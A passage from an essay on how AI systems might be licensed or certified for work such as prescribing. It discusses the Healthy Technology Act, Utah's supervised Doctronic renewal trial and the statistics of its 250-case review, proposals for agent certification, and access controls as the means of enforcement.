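Medicine, like the Navy, already has two kinds of approval. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves devices for a stated use, and the states license doctors. Device approval suits a program that looks for tumours in X-rays, but it suits a language model less well because patients can ask the model about anything. In 2025 Eric Bressman and colleagues asked in *JAMA Internal Medicine* whether it was time to license such software as a medical practitioner.

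The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would combine professional permission with a product regulator's review. An AI system could prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. Simply copying the human licence would leave out the FDA's review.

In January 2026, before Congress had acted, Utah announced a trial in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines without a doctor approving each one. The state relaxed some of its rules for the company under a temporary agreement, so this is closer to an exemption than to a licence. The trial excludes controlled drugs, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI handles that class alone.

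This resembles the supervised practice of a junior doctor, and it uses real patients' requests, which a simulator can only imitate. But the sample is small. If the doctors found no serious mistake in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The state has also limited the harm by choosing a task in which a human prescriber has already made the diagnosis and picked the drug. Such a trial can show whether the AI recognises that a patient should not simply have more of the same medicine, but not whether it could have chosen the medicine, though people usually assume that a doctor who does one well can do the other.

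Proposals for general-purpose agents are less developed. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who study the institutions that an economy of AI agents would need, have raised the possibility of occupational licensing, under which an agent would need permission to work in a particular field, as a lawyer or an electrician does. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues discuss certification, meaning ways for others to check claims about an agent's properties or behaviour before dealing with it. They also discuss identifiers for individual agents and ways to tie an agent to a person or company legally answerable for it.

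Besides an exam result, a certificate of this kind could include engineering evidence, such as which model the agent runs on, which tools it can use and who tested it. A list of tools is easy to check, but a claim that the agent follows safety rules is harder. Such a claim is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and a change to the agent's instructions can make it false.

Enforcement would also have to work differently for agents. Licensing keeps unqualified people away from electrical wiring partly because most of them don't know how to do it, and partly because those who do could be fined. A general-purpose agent may know enough to attempt almost any occupation, and a fine would not deter it. The practical way to limit it is to withhold access. A pharmacy's computer could reject any order without a valid certificate, and the pump controls in the invented plant could reject commands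 from any version of the agent that the plant's engineer had not approved.
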